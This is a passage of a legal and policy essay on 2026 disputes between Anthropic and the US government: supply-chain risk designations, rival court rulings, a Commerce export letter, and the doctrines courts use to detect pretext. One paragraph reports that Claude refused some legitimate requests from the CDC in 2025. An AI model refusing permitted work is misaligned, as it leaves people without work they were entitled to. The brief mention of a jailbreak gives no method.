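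Henderson's reading seems better. Congress replaced the older law's "adversary" with "any person", which is good evidence that it wanted to cover more kinds of supplier. But it kept the word "maliciously", which would add almost nothing if introducing an unwanted function for innocent reasons also counted as manipulation. The majority can reply that "manipulate" often has a neutral meaning and that Congress could have repeated "subvert" if it had wanted the narrower sense.

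The majority's broad reading also affects other firms. According to the National Law Review's account, a software company could now count as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or if it sends out updates.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Government action under review | Both directives and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
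| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing before the penalty | Required, because officials showed no urgency | Not required, because officials needed to act quickly |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that officials considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable |
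| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2–1 |

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings do not conflict legally because they concern different orders under different statutes. Lin's injunction stops agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and lifts Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. The section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It is unclear whether that prohibition would cover indirect uses, such as a contractor's accounting software with Claude built in. Some firms may drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the question.

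The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same quarrel. Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. He reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated years of that advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei's articles appeared, so it must have acted because of the contract. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations. In her view, officials were prepared to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company publicly, which suggests that they objected to the publicity.

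Each judge explains part of what happened. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid the designation by accepting the clause, and it is hard to believe that he would have designated the company if Amodei had signed. Lin relied on a later government filing to conclude that signing would not have saved Anthropic, but that filing is hard to reconcile with what Hegseth had said at the meeting. However, Anthropic's refusal of a contract term does not explain banning Claude from agencies with no military role or forbidding contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Those measures, which were before Lin but not Katsas, make more sense as a public punishment.

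Even on Katsas's account, the ultimatum comes close to coercion. Whether it was coercion depends on whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed Hegseth to order Anthropic to drop its restrictions, a question neither ruling settled.

The courts also disagreed about notice. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision nine days later, but the September majority found that it was enough for Anthropic to respond afterwards, given Hegseth's finding of urgency. That finding is hard to reconcile with his instruction that Anthropic keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The government can answer that replacing a model takes time and that it needed to avoid becoming more dependent on Claude in the meantime.

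On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also accused the majority of excusing skipped procedures by assuming that following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision, an assumption Lin had refused to make.

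*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by the start of December.

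In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the Washington ruling. A later National Law Review article reported no further action there after Lin's permanent injunction.

### May a buyer refuse a supplier who limits use?

The government's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that an army has to know its equipment will do what commanders lawfully order. A supplier that keeps control over certain uses makes that less certain. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to phone for an exception to one of the red lines. If an officer had four minutes to decide whether to let a system intercept incoming missiles, even a supplier willing to grant the exception would be too slow.

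There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or autonomous weapons, but can't remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But it argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute later urged the full appeals court to leave the designation in place and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

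The Pentagon had some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice, but military commanders could reasonably worry about discovering a similar problem in combat.

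This is a strong case for ending the contract, and nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could do so. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon also had another supplier, since OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break.

The argument also applies to some work outside the contract. If the Pentagon dropped Claude but a subcontractor built it into a targeting system, the limits would apply again, so officials have a fair reason to exclude it from such work. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and Michael never raised the problem in his memo. The argument does not justify Hegseth's wider boycott, because a boot manufacturer's email software has no effect on a commander's orders.

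If the September ruling survives, the Pentagon will also have a stronger threat to use in its next negotiation. Until 2026, a developer that refused a contract term mainly risked losing the contract. Now the Pentagon could also label it a national security risk, and it could lose other military contractors as customers, even if it had told the truth throughout and meant no harm.

### The June export letter

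On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models.

There was no strict legal contradiction between the executive order and Commerce's use of its export powers. Those powers come from Congress, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, although Trump could have told the department not to use the powers in this way. But the order offered developers little protection. The government had promised not to create a new licensing system, but it could use an existing one to do the same job overnight.

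Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Limiting the shutdown to foreign users would have been difficult, because a company that provides a model over the internet can't easily tell who is using it. Blocking foreign internet addresses might not have been enough, because American export rules can also treat the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Commerce withdrew the letter on 30 June, after 18 days.

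The security explanation is that someone had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. That would be a good reason to act quickly. Anthropic had been cautious with the earlier Mythos model, briefing senior officials before letting outsiders use it. If a jailbreak let people use a similar model to break into computer systems, waiting for a full hearing might have been reckless.

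An export restriction is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can. Officials may have chosen the restriction because they lacked a better option, such as the power to issue emergency orders that the FRONTIER Act would create.

The suspicion that the government targeted Anthropic rests mostly on circumstantial evidence. Anthropic was suing the government, a judge had already found that officials had probably retaliated against it, and the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of the company nine days before the letter. But the letter came from Commerce, not the Pentagon, and other officials had been trying to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Commerce also gave up after 18 days. A vindictive official might have held out longer, though he might also have stopped because he already had what he wanted.

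The public lacks the evidence that would decide between these explanations. The June episode left no court record like the one Lin used. It would help to know how serious the jailbreak was, whether Commerce had evidence of it before 12 June, and whether other developers' models had comparable weaknesses without attracting a letter. Press reports of the terms on which Commerce withdrew the letter can't settle the matter by themselves, because either side could omit an embarrassing condition from its account, such as a promise about the lawsuits.

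Without those facts, the jailbreak makes the security explanation plausible and the timing justifies asking for the documents, but neither establishes why Commerce acted. Anthropic would have faced another obstacle if it had gone to court to find out, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which companies challenge federal agencies. Several of Lin's findings against the Pentagon depended on that Act.

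The letter also affected OpenAI, which had to plan its next release knowing that Commerce could take a competitor's models off the market without a hearing, and that no published standard explained how to avoid the same treatment. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to show officials its model before launch and accept the changes they suggest. If that becomes the custom, releasing a leading model will in practice require the government's approval, although Trump had disclaimed such a system on 2 June.

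## How do courts tell a pretext from a safety decision?

American law has no general claim of pretext, so a firm has to bring a recognised claim, such as retaliation for speech or failure to explain a decision, and each requires different proof. If Anthropic had sued over the June export letter, it could not simply have asked a judge whether the jailbreak was the real reason.

### Threats

Officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like, but they may not use state power to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court applied this rule to officials who had no power to ban anything. A Rhode Island commission wrote to distributors about books it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed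 books. The Court held that the commission was running an unlawful system of censorship.

The leading modern case concerns Maria Vullo, who ran New York's regulator of banks and insurers, the Department of Financial Services. Some insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed broke state law, partly because it covered gun owners for intentional crimes. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018, Vullo allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. Three insurance businesses later paid fines and agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed policies, even lawful ones.

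An appeals court ordered the NRA's lawsuit against Vullo dismissed because none of her alleged actions was clearly unlawful on its own, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 2024 and read the allegations together. An official may try to persuade, the justices wrote, but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's authority and tone, whether she mentioned consequences, and how the recipient reacted. No single factor is decisive, according to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*.

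The ruling is useful to AI developers because the insurance violations were real. A regulator with a good case against a firm can still break the law by offering to drop the case in return for silence. But the justices decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described unlawful conduct by Vullo. In 2025, the appeals court dismissed *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* again, this time giving Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

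Coercion is also hard to prove when the firm under pressure quietly complies. Four weeks after the Vullo decision, the Supreme Court threw out Missouri's suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the challengers couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. Coercion is easier to prove when officials boast about it. According to Techdirt's *Andrew Ferguson stories*, a court ruled in spring 2026 against Pam Bondi, then attorney general, who had bragged on Fox News about her demands that platforms remove content.

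### Retaliation

To prove retaliation, a firm must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials responded harshly enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. A developer that loses permission to sell a model after its chief executive testifies before Congress will have little trouble showing the first two, but will find it harder to prove that the testimony caused the loss.

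The rule for mixed motives comes from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board refused to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, a teacher, citing both his call to a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and obscene gestures he had made at pupils. The Supreme Court required Doyle to show that the call was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision, but the board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Without this defence, a bad teacher could protect his job by phoning a radio station, and Birch, the developer in the earlier example, could protect an unsafe model by criticising ministers.

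The defence puts the burden of proof on the government, which is fair because the government has the files. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the Pentagon had not met that burden. But when a model is dangerous, the government can cite the danger as its reason, and nobody can observe what it would have done if the firm had kept quiet. The next best evidence is how the government treated other firms with the same problem.

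Criminal charges are harder to challenge. Someone who alleges a retaliatory prosecution must generally show that the authorities lacked probable cause, so one genuine offence can defeat the claim before a judge considers motive. Courts have not settled whether civil regulators can use the same rule.

### Licences and the speech status of models

Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the licensing system gave him too little protection. Under the ruling, a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly. The same safeguards in AI licensing would largely prevent an agency from blocking a developer by leaving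 its application undecided.

They apply only where a licence restricts expression, and the Supreme Court has since exempted permit systems that apply regardless of what the speaker says, such as permits for rallies in a park. A regulator who tests whether a model can break into computers would claim the same exemption, but a regulator who checks the model's answers for political bias would struggle to claim it.

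No court has settled whether AI models are speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to convey ideas to other people. The text a model generates would probably count as the user's speech, and the public's right to hear ideas also supports protecting it.

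The closest precedent also concerns export licences. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein to get one before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal appeals court treated his source code, the version people can read, as protected speech, but did not extend that protection to the version only a computer can read. Mark and Scher compare model weights to the computer-only version and point out that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

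The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because nobody can read the grooves of a record either, and the First Amendment still protects the song. Protection for outputs is no more certain. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

A developer's retaliation claim doesn't depend on whether models are protected speech, since testimony and newspaper articles are speech either way. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing even if models are protected, provided the procedure has adequate safeguards. If they are right, the dispute is mainly about how fast a regulator must decide and who must prove what.

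### Reasons that don't fit the evidence

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can cancel a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have considered the important evidence and the obvious alternatives, and explained how it reached its conclusion. Judges assess only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't offer new ones later.

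This is the easiest claim for many companies because they don't have to prove a bad motive. It can also be the least valuable, because an agency that loses may issue the same order again with a better explanation.

Judges occasionally reject an official explanation because they don't believe it. In 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that his explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to his department. The administration then dropped the question because the forms had to be printed.

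A different majority of justices held that adding the question could be a reasonable choice. The Court also accepted that an official may have political reasons besides the one he states. Ross lost because his stated reason had almost nothing to do with his decision. A regulator who worries about a dangerous model and also dislikes its maker would probably pass this test.

The challengers also had unusually good evidence. Judges normally look only at the file the agency compiles, and a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith to get evidence from outside it. The Act doesn't cover the president or most export controls, so neither Trump's order against Anthropic nor Commerce's June letter was open to an ordinary challenge under it.

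### Selective enforcement

A firm can argue that officials enforced a valid law against it alone. Cedar, the firm investigated over a late form, would prefer this argument to any other, but such arguments very rarely succeed.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles said prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. They showed that the defendants were black in all 24 such cases the local public defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't enough even to make prosecutors open their files. The defendants first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but had not.

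The justices wanted to stop every defendant from challenging the prosecutor's motives, and regulators need some of the same protection. But anyone who needs the files must first prove something the files would normally show. A developer is worse off in one respect, because there may be only five or six comparable companies, and their incident reports are often confidential. Publishing penalties, even anonymised ones, would help a wronged firm more than a lower legal standard that it couldn't find the evidence to meet.

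An earlier case, *Wayte v. United States* (1985), could work against developers that report their own accidents. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, but the government prosecuted only a few who had announced their refusal or been reported by others. Many of those prosecuted were vocal protesters, but the Supreme Court accepted that officials had simply pursued the offenders they knew about. An AI regulator could give the same explanation for investigating only the firms that report their own accidents.

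### The right to answer

The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before, or sometimes soon after, the government takes away someone's property or liberty. Judges decide how much procedure is necessary using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government, including any danger from delay. The government had stopped Eldridge's disability payments without holding a hearing first, and the Supreme Court found that written exchanges beforehand and a full hearing afterwards were enough.

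In a real emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut a dangerous mine immediately, noting that the operator could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days. Courts would probably uphold an emergency order to suspend a model if the developer could get temporary relief as quickly.

If the feared harm is at least a week away, giving the developer two days to reply adds little risk to the public. The reply may also correct a technical mistake, since the developer usually knows its model best. A fair hearing is less useful against an official who has already made up his mind, but it still forces him to put his reasons in writing and creates a record that a judge can later review.

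### Challenging an investigation

Since 1927, anyone who objects to an FTC demand for documents has generally had to refuse it and wait for the agency to ask a court to enforce it. This rule stops companies from delaying every inquiry with a lawsuit, but it leaves them exposed to investigations meant mainly to frighten them.

Media Matters, a left-leaning press watchdog, has helped create an exception. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then demanded the group's records. By late 2024, federal courts had blocked both demands as probable retaliation. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, later wrote to Microsoft about its chatbot.

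On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand of its own. It asked for the group's editorial methods, budgets and communications with other organisations, but omitted the legally required explanation of the suspected violation. A judge blocked the demand on 15 August, 53 days after Media Matters sued. In the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three appeal judges refused to suspend her order. They reasoned that the demand was already doing damage, because reporters were avoiding some stories and other groups had stopped cooperating. If Media Matters had to wait for the FTC to enforce the demand, the agency could continue that damage indefinitely without facing a judge.

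The judges stressed that the facts were probably unique and that Media Matters faced "daunting legal hurdles" before a final victory. The third judge called Media Matters' evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

On 13 April 2026, an appeals panel "tore into" the FTC's lawyer (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*). A week later, the agency withdrew its demand to Media Matters, which had been pending for eleven months, so nobody will learn who was right. The agency explained that it had settled related claims against advertisers (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*). In May, it promised never to issue a similar demand to the group (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*).

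The Supreme Court has since endorsed part of the exception. New Jersey's attorney general had ordered First Choice, a religious charity that opposes abortion, to hand over information identifying many of its donors, though his office had received no public complaints about the charity. In *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), all nine justices held on 29 April that the demand itself harmed the charity by scaring donors away, so the charity could sue before anyone enforced it. An official who tries to end such a case by backing down must also show that he won't do the same again. The case has gone back to the lower court, which must still decide whether the demand was unlawful.

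King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling "a new and potentially powerful tool" for companies that receive subpoenas. The ruling will probably help AI developers less than it helps charities. A demand for security logs doesn't discourage anyone from joining a cause, and the known subjects of the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are similarly ordinary. Anthropic could make a much better case for suing immediately if the agency asked about its dealings with political groups, as could METR if the agency asked for its donors' names.

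The FTC has argued that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suffered no irreparable harm from a similar subpoena that the agency later withdrew (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). If judges accept this argument, an agency could investigate a critic for months and withdraw the subpoena whenever it was about to lose.

### The main purpose

European judges can address improper motive more directly. After Yukos, the European Court of Human Rights changed its approach in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Ivane Merabishvili, a former Georgian prime minister, was in custody on charges that the judges accepted as well founded. He said that guards had taken him from his cell one night to see the chief prosecutor, and that the prosecutor had offered him freedom in return for information about a former president's bank accounts and the death of another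 prime minister.

The judges held that where the state has both a proper and an improper purpose, it breaches Article 18 if the improper one is predominant. They no longer required direct proof of an improper purpose and were willing to infer it from the circumstances. They also held that a purpose can change, and found by nine votes to eight that Georgia's main reason for holding Merabishvili had become to get information from him. The purpose of a model suspension could change in the same way if officials imposed it because of a real danger but kept it in force after the developer had fixed the flaw.

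The EU's own courts, which would review an order under the AI Act, apply a similar standard. To find a misuse of powers, they require objective and consistent evidence that the decision was made solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one stated.

The American and European tests can produce opposite results. Suppose a regulator issued an order mainly because she feared a cyberattack, but wouldn't have issued it if the developer had kept quiet. The developer wins under the American test because its speech made the difference, but loses under the European test because safety was the main purpose. If she mostly wanted revenge but would have issued the order anyway, the results reverse.

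The American rule seems better for safety regulation because it upholds orders that an impartial regulator would have made, even if the official who signed them was vindictive, and cancels orders that would not have been made without the wish to punish a critic.

### A suspension on mixed evidence

In another invented case, the founder of a developer called Elm testifies against a government bill. Two weeks later, a laboratory finds that Elm's model can plan an attack on a power grid in six of twenty attempts. Two competitors' models succeed in four and five. The regulator's staff recommend giving all three firms 30 days to fix the problem. The minister's office then telephones the regulator. The regulator gives the competitors 30 days but suspends Elm's model for 45 days without warning. The suspension order cites only the test result. In court, the regulator's lawyers add that four electricity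 companies use Elm's model and none uses the competitors' models.

| Claim | Elm's chances under American law |
|---|---|
| Coercion | Poor: nobody asked Elm for a concession |
| Retaliation | Good, if Elm can find out what the minister's office said |
| Freedman safeguards | Poor: the regulator tested a capability, not opinions |
| Arbitrary decision | Good: the order doesn't explain why Elm got worse treatment |
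| Selective enforcement | Uncertain: the electricity customers may make Elm a different case |
| No chance to answer | Fair: giving the competitors 30 days undermines the claim of urgency |

Elm's electricity company customers are a good reason for treating it differently. The regulator didn't give that reason at the time, so she can't use it to defend the order against the charge of being arbitrary. It can still support her defence that she would have suspended the model anyway. But her staff already knew about those customers when they recommended 30 days, so the outcome should depend on why the minister's office phoned. The regulator should win if the call was to warn of a planned attack on the grid, and Elm should win if it was about the testimony.

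To limit the danger, the judge could lift only part of the order. The model would stay unavailable to electricity companies while the regulator reconsiders, but everyone else could use it. American courts sometimes leave a flawed order in force while an agency corrects it.

### Deference on national security

The government's lawyers will often argue that a frontier model is a matter of national security, and judges are then much less willing to look for a pretext. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), challengers to a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries cited the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4 because it could reasonably have rested on security concerns. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that opinion, and a year later he wrote the census opinion, which rejected the government's stated reason.

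Judges have decent reasons for this caution. Officials see intelligence that courts don't, and wrongly lifting an order might contribute to a disaster, while wrongly upholding one usually costs a company money. These reasons are strongest when the dispute is about a prediction, such as how much damage a foreign spy service could do with a model. They are weaker when it is about whether the model has the dangerous ability at all, which an independent laboratory can test, and weaker still when it is about whether officials followed the law's procedure.

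A company can win even when courts defer to the government. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from labelling Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied on the firm's investments in 5G and AI and on an award that a Chinese ministry had given to its founder and hundreds of other entrepreneurs. The judge could see that this evidence was weak without knowing any secret information.

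### Secret evidence

Sometimes the government won't show the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal secrets about equipment on board, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading it. When the families obtained the report decades later, it described poor maintenance and seemed to contain little that needed to be secret.

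A later case gives companies some protection. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a naval site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but it would not review the president's conclusion.

Secrecy should be a smaller obstacle when the danger is a flaw in a model. The developer needs the details of a jailbreak to repair it, and it already has the model, which is more dangerous than those details. Officials may have to hide how they learned of the flaw, but they will rarely have a good reason to hide the flaw itself from the only company able to fix it. A judge can read whatever must stay secret in private, or let lawyers with security clearances argue about it.

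### Time and money

An emergency order can expire before any court rules on it. The government may then argue that there is nothing left to decide, though judges sometimes hear the case anyway if officials could issue another order that would also expire before review. A firm can ask for temporary relief within days, but the judge must then guess at the government's motive before seeing most of the documents, which favours the government because it holds them.

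A developer that wins a case against the federal government will usually get the order cancelled but no compensation for lost sales. It usually can't make the responsible official pay either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people may not sue federal officers for damages over retaliation for speech unless Congress allows it.

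## Do independent courts and divided power protect firms from expropriation?

A developer that can't expect compensation for a wrongful order has to weigh that risk before it builds anything, because its bargaining position is weaker afterwards. While a company is still choosing where to dig a mine, for example, governments offer it low taxes and quick permits. Once the mine is running, the owner can't move it, and the government gains by raising the tax or rewriting the licence. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies.

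### What an AI developer can't take with it

Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 billion on a data centre that would earn $15 billion above its running costs. If the site closed, the developer could sell the chips for $4 billion. Once the site is open, the government can take almost $11 billion of the earnings in new taxes or charges, and the developer will still do slightly better by staying than by closing and selling the chips.

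If the developer puts the chance of this at 50 percent, it expects to keep $9.5 billion and doesn't build. If courts or other checks cut the chance to 20 percent, it expects to keep $12.8 billion and builds. The government benefits from those checks too, because without them it has no data centre to tax.

Economists call this a commitment problem. The government would like to promise fair treatment, but everyone knows it will later have a reason to break the promise. Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014) argue in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* that independent judges can leave both sides better off by holding the state to its promise, because investment then rises and tax receipts rise with it.

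A data centre is the asset most exposed to the obsolescing bargain, because its owner cannot move the building or its grid connection. The owner can ship the chips abroad only if the government allows it. If an export ban cut the chips' resale value to $1 billion, the government in the example could take almost $14 billion. A developer that rents its computing power has less to lose directly, but the company that owns the data centre faces the same problem.

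Model weights are files, so a company could quickly copy them to another country if export law allowed it. But a copy abroad doesn't stop a government from using the one it has seized at home. Researchers can leave too, but they have families, need visas, and would have to find another vast supply of chips abroad.

A seized AI developer soon loses value without its staff, so its bargain with the state doesn't become obsolete all at once, as a mine's can. This protects the developer less when officials care more about controlling its current model than about getting the next one.

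### England after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the classic account of how a state makes its promises believable, argues that new institutions after the revolution of 1688 allowed the English government to commit credibly to upholding property rights. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and dismissed judges who displeased them. After the revolution, Parliament gained control of taxation, and an act of 1701 gave judges lifetime appointments.

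*Constitutions and Commitment* takes its evidence from the capital markets. The English government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million by 1697, so lenders had evidently become much more willing to trust it.

In the theory, as PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises it, a rule that the ruler can readily revise has very different effects from the same rule when he can't. Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaiming mandatory AI licensing was a rule he could readily revise, since he could have cancelled it with a signature.

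Historians have challenged the English story. Gregory Clark (1996) studied land prices and rates of return from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that private property became safer after the 1688 revolution. It seems to have been fairly safe already. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and moved mainly with wars.

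These findings weaken the claim that the 1688 revolution made property secure, but they are consistent with a narrower claim, that Parliament's control of taxes eventually made the state a better borrower. The delay matters for drafting AI laws because investors may not trust a new safeguard until they have seen a government obey it against its own wishes.

### Five telephone networks

Telephone companies are a closer comparison for a regulated AI developer. Their money is sunk in cables, and voters like low bills, so a regulator can ruin the owners by holding prices below cost without seizing the company. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) calls this "administrative expropriation" and compares how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom dealt with it.

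*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* found that a wide range of regulatory procedures can work well as long as something restrains arbitrary action by officials. These restraints are limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing those limits, and a body able to enforce both. Jamaica, for example, wrote a guaranteed return into its telephone company's licence, and the company could ultimately appeal to judges in London. A later paper, *The Institutions of Regulation*, concludes that the details of pricing and competition rules matter only once such restraints are in place.

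Investment in British telecommunications rose sharply even though Parliament can change any law by a simple majority. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, credit the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several weaker protections that reinforced one another. The government had put the price rules in the company's licence, which was harder to rewrite than a policy statement.

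A government could similarly protect AI developers by writing limits on suspension into their licences. The drawback is that such terms are hard to change. A formula for telephone charges can last for years, but a licence that locked in today's safety tests for ten years would soon be useless or dangerous. It would make more sense to lock in the procedure, such as the developer's right to see the evidence, and let the tests change.

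### Judges on paper and in practice

Case studies of five countries can't show how common a pattern is, so economists have also compared more countries statistically. *Judicial Checks and Balances* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2004) covered 71 countries. It scored judicial independence by how long senior judges serve and whether past rulings bind later ones, relying mainly on national constitutions. The United States got the top score of one and Vietnam got zero.

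Moving from the American score to the Vietnamese one was associated with a fall of 2.19 points on a 1-to-5 index of property rights. After controlling for income, latitude and ethnic divisions, the fall was 1.88 points, which is still very large. Constitutional review, the power of courts to strike down laws under a constitution that is hard to amend, had a weaker link with property rights and a more consistent one with democracy and human rights. A developer punished for criticising ministers would need both kinds of protection.

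Of the study's measures of "economic freedom", only the property-rights index is relevant to expropriation. Some of the others are a poor guide for AI policy because they measure the number of steps needed to start a business and the strength of employment law. On a similar scale, a country that required developers to test their models for weapons risks might score as less free.

Judges may also have less independence in practice than the law grants them. Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, therefore measured independence in law (de jure) separately from independence in practice (de facto). Across 57 countries, only de facto independence was associated with faster economic growth.

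Voigt and his co-authors repeated the test eleven years later with 104 countries and growth from 1990 to 2008. Their de facto score is based on factors such as how long judges actually served, whether anyone removed them early, whether their pay kept up with prices, and how often other branches failed to carry out rulings. It had almost no correlation with the de jure score (−0.01). A country with fully independent judges grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than one with fully dependent judges. A more realistic improvement of one standard deviation was associated with 0.3 points of extra growth a year, which would make a country about 6 percent richer after twenty years. De jure independence again had no detectable effect.

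This seems to contradict La Porta and colleagues, who found that written rules matter a lot. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The experts who rated property rights for the 1–5 index also considered legal protection, so a country with good laws may have received a good rating whether or not officials obeyed them. The growth figures don't have that problem, and they support judging a country by what its officials do rather than by its written rules.

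The de facto scores are odd for individual countries. The United States gets 0.54, below Russia at 0.69, Iran at 0.93 and Myanmar at 0.97. Voigt and colleagues admit that a dictator who fills a court with friends has no reason to dismiss them or cut their pay, so his court may score very well. Such errors usually obscure a real relationship rather than create a false one, and the estimate rose to 1.5 points when they dropped nine countries with very incomplete data, including Iran. But the index is still too unreliable to show whether a company is safer in one particular country than another, such as the United States or Russia.

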